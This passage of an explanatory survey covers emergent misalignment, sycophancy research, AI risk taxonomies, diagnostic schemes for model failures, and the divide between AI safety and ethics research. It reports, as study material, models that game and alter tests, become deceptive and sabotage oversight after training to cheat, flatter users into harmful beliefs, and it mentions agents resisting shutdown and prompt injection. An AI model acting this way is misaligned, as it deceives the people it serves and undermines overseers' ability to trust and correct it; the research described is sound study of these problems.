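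Much of this damage had little to do with bad examples. Training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%. Across the four model families, it reduced consistency by 60%, compared with 75% for insecure code. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models' ratings for care and fairness fell, but most of the models trained on insecure code kept those ratings high. This difference is better evidence for collapse, because it suggests the misaligned models weren't answering as villains would. Scores on a general knowledge test showed no clear decline, so the models hadn't simply become less capable.

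Costa and Vicente think that a collapse and a shift towards a darker character can happen together. They propose training a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep its characters distinct. If it still became misaligned, collapse would not be necessary for misalignment. On all three accounts, many behaviours would have a common cause in one change inside the model. But a developer would need to know which account is right to choose a repair, because suppressing one bad character won't restore a model's ability to tell characters apart.

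### Flattery and agreement

Many researchers measure sycophancy with a single score, but *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) divides it into agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user. The paper compares both with genuine agreement, where the user is right. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, a model could say "You are brilliant" and still give the correct answer of 6, or it could accept the 5 without a compliment.

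The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour by taking the model's average internal activity when the behaviour was present and subtracting the average when it was absent. They compared the directions on a scale where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated. In one model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement scored 0.99 in the early layers, which process the text first, but 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout.

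Steering also separated the behaviours. Pushing the model towards sycophantic agreement increased that agreement by an average of 17 percentage points and changed the other behaviours by about one point at most. The behaviours still separated, though less cleanly, on harder questions, such as what lies beneath Denver airport when the user suspects a secret military base. Earlier researchers could turn "sycophancy" up or down as a whole, probably because a direction built from mixed examples overlaps with several narrower ones.

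Vennemeyer and colleagues worked mainly with arithmetic and simple facts, and they had no realistic test of flattery. Their experiments also show only that steering can change one behaviour without changing the other. Ordinary training might still change both at once.

Sycophancy can be several things and still belong to a broader cluster, because traits that correlate can also vary separately. Tall people tend to weigh more, but anyone can gain weight without growing taller. In Petrova and Burden's results, the general factor accounts for about 78% of the variance in sycophancy between models (the square of sycophancy's loading on that factor), so two models with the same general score can still flatter their users to different degrees. The 78% figure also doesn't show whether sycophantic agreement and praise use the same internal mechanisms.

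Emergent misalignment is also partly unified and partly varied. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could score very differently on the individual behaviours. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors.

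The right level of detail depends on the job, as it did for antifreeze proteins in fish. A developer who wants to know whether some training data has damaged a model can use the broad category. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which OpenAI's tests detected no misaligned answers. A developer trying to protect the man with the coded messages needs a narrower category, because the chatbot harmed him by accepting his premise, and a version that had only stopped complimenting him could still accept it.

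### How far does the cluster reach?

The coding agent that altered its tests may belong in this cluster too, because a language model controls it. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. Reward gaming and deception therefore seem to be linked inside a model. A company that finds its agent gaming tests has a reason to check whether the agent also lies to users.

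The hospital score had no such connection, because it had not learned to imitate characters from text. We cannot use correlations among chatbots' behaviours to determine whether another hospital's score is biased.

Human misuse also lies partly outside the cluster. Petrova and Burden's scenarios include harmful requests, and a model that refuses them makes some crimes harder. But a fraudster's intentions are not a property of the model, and a model can write an honest-looking email for someone who has lied about its purpose. Effects on society can be even further from the cluster. A model with the top score on all 37 behaviours could still make the same unintentional mistake for every employer that relied on it.

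## What do existing AI risk taxonomies divide by, and do they work?

AI risks include things as loosely connected as a chatbot's flattery, a user's fraud and a mistake that many employers share, so anyone who lists them has to decide how to group them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks taken from 74 documents that classify AI risks. An entry can be as broad as "privacy risks" or as narrow as one way of leaking data, so the total is not a count of separate dangers.

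The team, based mainly at MIT, wanted to reduce the confusion caused by using one word for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens. The word "AI" causes similar confusion. Of the 74 documents, 27 never define the kind of AI they cover, and most of the others are about language models, generative AI or general-purpose AI.

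### The MIT repository

Slattery and colleagues found that some writers group AI risks by cause and others by the resulting harm. They could not fit both approaches into one taxonomy, so they built two.

The causal taxonomy in "The AI Risk Repository", adapted from one that Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. An outcome is intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and deployment is the release of a system for use.

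| Question | Share of classified risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI 42%, humans 38%, other 21% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other about 30% |
| When does it occur? | After deployment 62%, before 13%, other 25% |

The team could not classify 245 of the 1,725 risks in this way. For 136 of them, the original document gave too little information. Another 87 were not risks by the team's definition, such as an entry that read only "Governance - Regulation", and some of the rest were too broad. If we add the risks whose intent was unclear, the share without a definite answer about intent is

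(245 + 0.30 × 1,480) / 1,725 ≈ 40%

This partly reflects how people write about AI risk. The team kept to each document's wording and did not guess at the intended meaning, so they gave vague labels to risks that were described vaguely.

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. Its seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains, are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The team started from an existing taxonomy of language-model risks and added the seventh domain because many risks did not fit. The team could classify 87% of the risks this way. The average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. More than three-quarters of the documents discuss AI system safety, but only 7% discuss risks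 from AI systems interacting with one another, and only 3% discuss the welfare of AI systems.

These figures show what writers worry about, and the team did not estimate how likely or severe the risks are. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier version of the repository with the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of AI failures and harms. Researchers emphasised governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation. But news reports are selective too, since journalists are more likely to cover a fake video of a celebrity than a gradual decline in the quality of office work.

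### The same case in five taxonomies

Other taxonomies divide risks differently. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, where somebody deliberately does harm; malfunctions, where a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society. In 2023 the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell proposed dividing large-scale harms by accountability. Their first category covers harms that came from so many creators that nobody in particular is responsible. They divide the rest by whether the creators failed to foresee the harm, knowingly tolerated it or intended it. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's taxonomy, which divides risks by where they originate: in the system's input, in inference (the process of producing an answer), in its output, or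 outside the technology.

The table shows where each taxonomy might put the case of the man with the coded messages.

| Taxonomy | Divides by | Where his case might go |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, causal | Cause, intent and timing | AI or "other"; unintentional; after deployment |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain | Kind of hazard or harm | Overreliance and unsafe use, or false or misleading information |
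| Bengio and colleagues | How the harm arises | Malfunction, or systemic risk |
| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference |
| Bagehorn and colleagues | Where the risk originates | Output |

His place in the causal taxonomy depends partly on which definition of "other" we use. Slattery and colleagues use "other" for risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI, which describes his case well. The project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines it only as some other or ambiguous reason, so a reader of that page might well choose "AI". The timing is also debatable, because the conversations took place after deployment but the training that made the chatbot sycophantic came earlier.

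Bengio and colleagues say that their three categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and his case shows why. They count misleading advice as a malfunction. But they discuss chatbots that reinforce harmful beliefs under malicious use, while noting that the effect may be unintended, and refer readers to the section on human autonomy, which they class as a systemic risk. The hospital score isn't general-purpose AI, so their scheme doesn't cover it. The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

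For Critch and Russell, the answer depends on what the company knew. If it sincerely expected the chatbot to do people good, the harm was "worse than expected". If it knew that flattery was making some users ill and kept it because flattered users stayed longer, this was "wilful indifference". The chatbot's replies and the man's illness could be identical in the two cases. (Many users would have to suffer before the harm counted as large-scale.)

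IBM's scheme seems to give the clearest answer, but "output" is where the problem appears, and the problem probably originates in training. Bagehorn and colleagues also list false content under output. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM's atlas now has a fifth category, "agentic". An agent is a kind of system rather than a place within one, so a risk that arises when an agent reads a malicious web page could reasonably go under either "inference" or "agentic".

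### Do different people choose the same label?

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database has several taxonomies, some of which classify incidents by cause and others by harm. A taxonomy can't serve as a common language if two people using it put the same incident in different categories. Few studies have measured how consistently people apply such categories, and most of those are small.

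One of the larger tests is in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children. The researchers checked agreement on the labels for 150 of them. Alpha, a measure on the same scale as kappa, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure behind it. Kappa was 0.58 for deciding which incidents were worst cases. The researchers consider 0.73 acceptable and the other two figures only moderate.

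Causes may be harder to label because news reports often leave them out. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) suggests that annotators infer the cause from general technical knowledge and the labels of similar past incidents. This is a sensible way to find a likely cause, but it could make a category look more uniform than it is. If annotators assume that a new case of biased hiring software had the same cause as the last one, such cases will seem to share a cause in the database.

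Engineers who investigate their own systems have more information. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of AI services into four root causes, such as faulty infrastructure or a badly configured model. A second round of labelling on 31 of the failures gave a kappa of 0.89. Better information probably helped, but so did a detailed rulebook. It is also easier to tell that a server crashed than why a model is biased.

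The highest figure comes from *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), whose author and one outside annotator agreed on all 20 incidents they labelled, for a kappa of 1.00. Twenty is too few to establish near-perfect agreement. If the two would agree on only 86% of incidents in the long run, their chance of agreeing on 20 in a row would still be

0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%

Two of the 20 incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up. Both annotators classified them by their legal consequences, although the taxonomy had a category for the mechanism, a model producing false content. The annotators agreed perfectly, but on a label that doesn't identify the mechanism.

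Harms are not always easier to label than causes. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged five incidents and disagreed most about harm, a subject on which two of them had much less background than the third. On average, the tags they shared made up 71% of all the tags they used. ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was about 55%.

Better definitions can reduce disagreement between annotators. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) used disagreements from nine rounds of labelling, with more than 1,000 labels for 39 incidents, to find contentious definitions. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes from similar work that revising definitions can't remove all disagreement, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

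Language models can label far more incidents than people can. When Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the risks in the MIT repository into the seven domains, its labels matched the MIT team's 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches were defensible. For example, one entry describes an ideal system that someone uses for a purpose its creators did not intend. GPT-4o called this misuse, while the MIT team had put it under AI system safety. A single reviewer had assigned each MIT label, with team discussion where needed, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4o was wrong. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people outside their team would classify new risks the same way.

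*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security weakness, and treated the models' agreement as a sign of confidence. But different models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts. The researchers also warn that the labels are less reliable for the 342 incidents from news stories than for the thousands from technical security reports.

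### Does a label point to a remedy?

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the causal taxonomy to choose interventions, requiring training for risks that come from human decisions and setting technical standards for risks that come from AI systems. The hospital score doesn't fit this advice, because a human decision caused its bias and a technical change removed most of it.

Knowing that a harm was intentional helps a little, because we know to look for somebody to stop, but we still don't know how to stop them. A criminal who fakes an executive's voice and a terrorist who asks a chatbot about pathogens both count as human, intentional and after deployment. Yet banks can help to stop the criminal, while DNA manufacturers can help to stop the terrorist.

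The domains have the same weakness. Racial bias in the hospital score and in résumé screening both fall under discrimination, although they needed different fixes. The coding agent that cheated on its tests falls in a different domain from the hospital score, although the same kind of audit could detect both problems.

Narrower entries are more useful. IBM's software links individual risks to recommended actions and to detectors, which are programs that watch for a particular problem. One detector looks for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read. An engineer who knows the risk is prompt injection knows which detector to install, but knowing only that a risk arises during inference isn't enough to choose one. However, recommending a remedy doesn't prove that it works.

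Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 incident entries and used a language model to classify the reported responses in 6,893 of them. They had to add four categories to MIT's list of mitigations to cover responses such as lawsuits, product restrictions, compensation and denial. The new categories made up 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the database. They did not check whether any response reduced harm, or even whether the organisation carried it out. Companies might respond to one type of incident in the same way every time because that response is cheap, rather than because it works. Better evidence would come from trying a repair that worked in one case on other cases, both inside and outside the same category.

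Taxonomies are easier to defend as checklists. A hospital buying a chatbot could go through the 24 MIT subdomains so that it doesn't forget privacy while concentrating on accuracy. A checklist should leave out as little as possible, and it doesn't matter much whether the risks under each heading share a mechanism.

### Diagnostic manuals for AI models

Some researchers would rather classify what has gone wrong in the model than the harm it does. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026), who trained as a physician, proposes classifying AI disorders by mechanism rather than by symptom. For example, two models might both make up facts, one because it learned errors from its training data and the other because its instructions push it to answer even when it is unsure. Correcting the data or rewriting the instructions would therefore not help both models.

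M-CARE sorts 20 cases into five categories, mostly by whether the problem lies in the model's trained weights (the "core"), its instructions and surroundings (the "shell"), or a conflict between them. The fifth category is an exception that collects edge cases and lessons about method. The largest category contains seven cases that Jeong traces to training on people's ratings, which can reward a model for seeming helpful. This category includes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter users excessively, and the man's chatbot would probably belong there too. Developers could test whether these cases share a cause by comparing a model before and after this training to see whether the behaviours appear together.

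Jeong grades the evidence for each case from level 1 (self-reports and anecdotes) to level 4 (experiments that another group has repeated). Eight cases are at level 1, eleven at level 2, one at level 3 and none at level 4. All eight level 1 cases come from one AI agent, Hazel_OC, which posted reports on its own behaviour on a social network for agents. These eight include five of the seven cases in the largest category. Jeong accepts that four of this agent's conditions might be parts of a single profile, in which case M-CARE has split one problem into four.

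One of the four is "Clarification Aversion Syndrome". Over 30 days, the agent received 76 ambiguous instructions, asked no questions about them, and interpreted only 54% correctly. Jeong attributes this to training, and argues that new instructions can at best relieve a problem that comes from training. Yet when the agent was told to ask for clarification, none of its work needed redoing over a ten-day trial. The instruction may have hidden the cause without removing it, but the category gave no reason to expect such an easy remedy.

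The level 3 case is an experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5. Two copies of the model played ten matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Without special instructions, they cooperated about 95% of the time. When Jeong told one copy to be aggressive and win, and the other never to lose, they cooperated about 20% of the time. Only the instructions had changed, which is good evidence that instructions can override a model's usual behaviour. The experiment gives little support to the other categories.

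It is also unclear how far the effect extends. Jeong tested other games and reports an effect index of 0.58 for Avalon, 0.35 for Codenames and 0.10 for chess. Before rescaling, the measured changes in these three games were 0.22, 0.22 and 0.24. Jeong says the ranking holds under several ways of measuring, but on these figures it comes from the rescaling.

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) follows DSM-III more closely, with diagnostic criteria for five syndromes. Each set lists the signs a model must show, signs that strengthen the diagnosis, and other explanations to rule out. It places sycophancy at the mild end of a spectrum that extends to active deception, whereas M-CARE groups sycophancy with failing to ask questions and failing to stop.

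Jeong says the criteria ensure that two independent clinicians would reach the same diagnosis. That needs testing, because psychiatrists did not agree well on diagnoses of depression even when they had explicit criteria. Jeong had applied the new criteria to one case report, which is not enough to measure agreement, let alone show whether models with the same diagnosis respond to the same treatment.

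Jeong's examples for two of the syndromes are also doubtful, since neither is a confirmed case. The example of a conflict between core and shell is a Mistral model that survived a simulation between 15% and 95% of the time, depending on the character it played. Jeong first called this a disorder, then reclassified it as a trait because it had appeared only in a stress test. The example of a disorder of excessive rigidity is a Claude Haiku model whose rigidity, in Jeong's judgement, does not seem to harm it.

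## Should one research field cover all of it?

A taxonomy can list both the hospital score and the coding agent even if no researcher studies both. Two main communities study AI's harms. People in "AI ethics" mostly study discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms to people whom AI systems already affect. People in "AI safety" mostly study how to keep capable systems reliable and under human control, and many of them fear that such systems could cause human extinction. Häggström (2024) quotes a 2022 talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then new to safety work at OpenAI, said he had recently learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström considers this exaggerated, but less so than one might wish.

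### The case for a single field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the two communities belong together. On their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. This covers work on both biased lending software and agents that resist shutdown. They know that many researchers and organisations reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophes, but they are asking which concept it would be best to have.

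They judge a concept of AI safety by whether it explains what makes the field's main research programmes a single field, and whether it helps to reduce the harm that AI does. They compare their proposal with two narrower ones. One would limit the field to catastrophic harms from future systems, and the other to the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

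They argue that both limits exclude work that already counts as AI safety. Most technical research uses existing models, and a method for detecting unusual inputs has no special connection with catastrophe. Bostrom's argument that capable agents would have reasons to gain resources is philosophy, so a field limited to engineering would exclude it. They add that a field restricted to catastrophes would miss causes that catastrophes share with other harms. For example, language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because their training data contained such material.

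That example is a good argument against dividing the field by severity of harm. If both problems come from the training data, the people working on them should read each other's papers. The example supports studying the mild and severe harms of language models in one field. It gives no reason to include the harms of predictive systems such as the hospital score, which was not trained on hate speech or bomb manuals.

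Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for a single field does not depend on AI harms having a common cause, though, because a shared aim can also unite a field. To prevent illness and injury, public-health researchers study vaccines, cigarettes and seat belts, which affect health in unrelated ways.

A shared aim is not enough to make a field worthwhile, however. Its researchers also need methods they can use on different problems, as public health researchers use the same statistics and kinds of trial on very different problems. Research on AI harms has some shared methods, such as checking a score against something the system did not optimise. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* proposes institutions that many kinds of AI research could share, including a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, and expert bodies that audit models and try to replicate claims.

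For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first funds whichever projects it expects to prevent the most harm, and politicians consult whoever knows most about preventing it. The other two do the same, but one considers only future catastrophes and the other only engineering. The first community comes out best, but mainly because they assume it chooses well. A real field with a wide remit might choose badly. The comparison also leaves out anyone who might do the work a narrower field neglects. Cardiologists can ignore kidneys without harming kidney patients, because the hospital employs other specialists.

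Their more practical argument is about gatekeeping. Suppose two papers report similar experiments on today's models, but only one describes them as a step towards controlling future systems. If AI safety means preventing future catastrophes, only that paper counts as safety research, even though it contributes no more than the other. They also worry that companies could talk about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation. They recommend that researchers on social and catastrophic harms publish in the same places, that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders consider projects that never mention catastrophe.

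Their field would still exclude some ethical work, such as asking whether a government has the right to let software decide asylum claims. That question is about legitimate power rather than how much harm the software does.

### Concept creep

Concept creep is the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. The psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced the term, gives the example of bullying. In the 1970s, the word meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against someone less powerful. The concept later spread horizontally to new kinds of cases, such as adults shunning a colleague, and vertically to milder ones, such as a single unintended act.

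Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has spread both horizontally, to injustice and human extinction, and vertically, to milder psychological harms such as anxiety or compulsive use. They start from safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. By this standard, the main concerns of both AI ethics and existential-risk research are additions to the older meaning. The case of the man with the coded messages fits that older meaning fairly well, because it included severe psychological injury. The hospital score fits it partly, because missing treatment is a harm to health, but engineers would not have treated the unfairness itself as a central safety concern.

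Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the widening is good overall. One benefit is that people assessing a system look for more of the ways it could hurt someone, and for interactions between risks. Another is that a wide concept puts pressure on developers to specify which harms they mean. This could improve safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry introduced them more than sixty years ago, and most safety cases still deal mainly with physical harm.

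The drawbacks of a single field include quarrels over what belongs in it and a remit too large for anyone to manage. A vague concept of safety also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing". Fearnley and Habli therefore see value in keeping some boundaries between safety, ethics and governance, partly so that it is clear who is responsible for what.

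Some people in AI safety want much firmer boundaries. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone: "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks." Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, advises people worried about deepfakes to say "deepfakes". Albergotti agrees, and compares broadly defined AI safety to a workplace-safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He also fears that political fights over diversity in AI-generated images could damage work on the risk of biological weapons.

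Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the meaning had always been broad and that others were trying to narrow it. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a newsletter post by a founding research director of the UK's AI safety institute, gives a different history. According to the post, people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and included problems like self-driving car crashes to make their own concern more respectable. Knowing which history is right would not settle which meaning would be most useful now.

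The advice to use precise words is sound, but it does not require separate fields. A cancer specialist can say "leukaemia" without leaving oncology. Albergotti's comparison is also weaker for research than for an agency, because no single staff has to do all of a field's work. The variety of risks is a better reason to check which findings carry over than to give up the word, as with the calls to abolish "emotion" and "concept".

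### A separate field for catastrophic risk

The newsletter post reports that people later popularised the name "AI existential safety" to resist the dilution of "AI safety". In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone define this field as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable in moral significance to human extinction. They expect such risks to come mainly from future systems more capable and more general than today's.

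The best case for separating this work is that it needs different methods and sources of funding. Researchers can study thousands of biased decisions and measure whether a fix helped. They can't observe repeated extinctions, so research on that risk has to rely more on theory, forecasts and experiments with weaker systems. Companies also have a commercial reason to stop a chatbot from misleading their customers, so charitable funding may achieve more if it goes to dangers that no customer will pay to prevent.

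These are good reasons to have specialists and dedicated grants, but weaker reasons for specialists to ignore other researchers, since training data can cause both mild and severe harms. If existential risk can also build up from smaller harms, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis holds, existential risk research that excluded them would miss part of its subject.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a broad field could still put catastrophic risk first. It would do so when the work deserved priority on its merits, which they suspect it often would not. But people who agree to go by merit can still disagree completely. Suppose a project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, its expected benefit is

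8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives

A researcher who thinks AI has practically no chance of escaping human control would expect the same project to save nobody. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe this disagreement about probability as arguably one of the root differences between the communities, and trace many of their disputes about urgency and resources to it. Neither side would learn what the probability is from a broader definition of the field.

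### How often do the two communities engage?

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied 3,555 papers. They took 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they took the other 1,780 from an existing collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

The language model GPT-6 Luna read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measured how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. "Integration" measured how far it combined their concerns. Counting scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high sorts the papers into four groups. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

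| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengaged papers made up 95.4% of the total. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, though only 1.5% of ethics papers were.

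To check the scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves rated all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three small groups, along with 100 random papers from the large one. Their agreement with the model was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever they disagreed and changed their own ratings when persuaded, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the revised ratings were not independent of the model.

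The small groups could therefore be quite inaccurate. Even if all 100 of the random papers were classified correctly, 3% of the disengaged papers could plausibly be misclassified, because a sample of 100 would then contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That would be about 100 papers, compared with 163 in the three small groups combined. The main result would hold, because more than 92% of the papers would still be disengaged.

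It is harder to know what disengagement means. A paper on making image recognition harder to fool would get low scores even if its authors had never thought about AI ethics, so low scores alone don't show the deliberate refusal to engage that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe. They also don't compare these fields with other pairs, and most papers on heart disease probably don't discuss the priorities of kidney specialists either.

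The stronger evidence of a missed opportunity is that the two fields study some of the same problems, including opaque models, misleading benchmarks, criminal misuse and data that differ from the training data. They often ask different questions about these problems. When the data change, for example, safety researchers tend to ask whether a model still performs well, and ethics researchers tend to ask whether it is still fair. Each field also has problems largely to itself. Only the ethics papers used terms for topics such as facial recognition and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, while concerns about outsiders tampering with an agent's reward signals appeared mostly in the safety papers.

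Papers that engage with the other field are more likely to discuss values. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging or confrontational papers covered making models robust against attack, although 20% of the disengaged papers did. One author assigned these topics from titles and abstracts, without an independent check, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

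### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration instead. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and linked those who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

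That figure hides a large middle group. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both kinds of keyword, which made them "mixed". Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. For each collaboration across the divide, these percentages imply about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, which gives

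(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83%

This matches the published total, leaving no room for a third group. The calculation must therefore have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side, so the 83% does not mean that nearly everyone belongs clearly to one community.

If those collaborations had formed at random, about 51% would have stayed within a community, so 83% is still much higher than chance. But the method guarantees part of that difference, because two people who write a paper together both receive its keywords. If they write all their papers together, they must get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled, but shuffling removes this automatic agreement only from the comparison networks, so it remains in their result.

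They also warn that the links between the communities are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. That figure was 53% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network, regardless of what its members study. The distance between authors is a clearer sign of separation, since only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach one another in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

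### Why are they separate?

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the two fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, since the communities' topics overlap. Differences in subject explain some of the distance, because a specialist in facial recognition has little reason to write with someone who studies reward tampering. But those differences don't easily explain why papers on shared technical problems so rarely connect the fields.

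Researchers' training probably matters. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with a technical focus tended to place less value on research with human participants and collaborated across disciplines less often. This could slow work on cases like that of the man with the coded messages. A computer scientist can find out which internal signals make a chatbot agree with its user, but someone has to study users to learn how that agreement affects them. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so the sample may be unusually open to such work.

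There is less evidence on funding. AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and longtermist abstractions* points out that OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 specifically for making superhuman AI systems safe. Such grants give researchers a reason to choose one subject over another, but the communities could have separated first and attracted different funders later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding but accept that it may be one of the main causes of the most hostile exchanges.

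Safety and ethics researchers also differ in their values. Bristow and colleagues describe safety research as mainly utilitarian, seeking the greatest benefit for the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics research gives more weight to people who are already disadvantaged. So two researchers could agree on how likely each harm is and still fund different projects. Bristow and colleagues also warn that the two camps are partly stereotypes, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing groups. Research could also be divided by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm, which would separate the hospital score from fraud but group it with a coding agent that deletes a database by mistake.

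A funder could test some of these explanations. It could invite safety and ethics researchers to propose joint projects, choose among the good proposals by lottery, and check five years later whether the winners still worked with the other group more often than the losers did. If so, the two groups had probably been kept apart by a lack of money or by not knowing each other. If the winners went back to their old colleagues as soon as the grants ended, differences in subject or values would be the more likely explanation.

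None of these explanations shows whether the harms have common causes, since researchers can quarrel over a single problem or cooperate on several unrelated ones. Even if the causes differ, researchers may need to work together, because a remedy for one harm can make another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would have counted those methods as a success. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that a model could pass only by both resisting misuse and treating groups fairly. Researchers could build one without first agreeing on a name for their field.

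## Should one law or several govern it?

A legislature that regulates AI has to specify which systems its law covers. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviews schemes for governing AI and finds three ways to do this. It judges each scheme by whether the scheme covers the right systems, whether non-experts can apply it, and whether it will still make sense when the technology has changed.

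### Three ways to decide what a law covers

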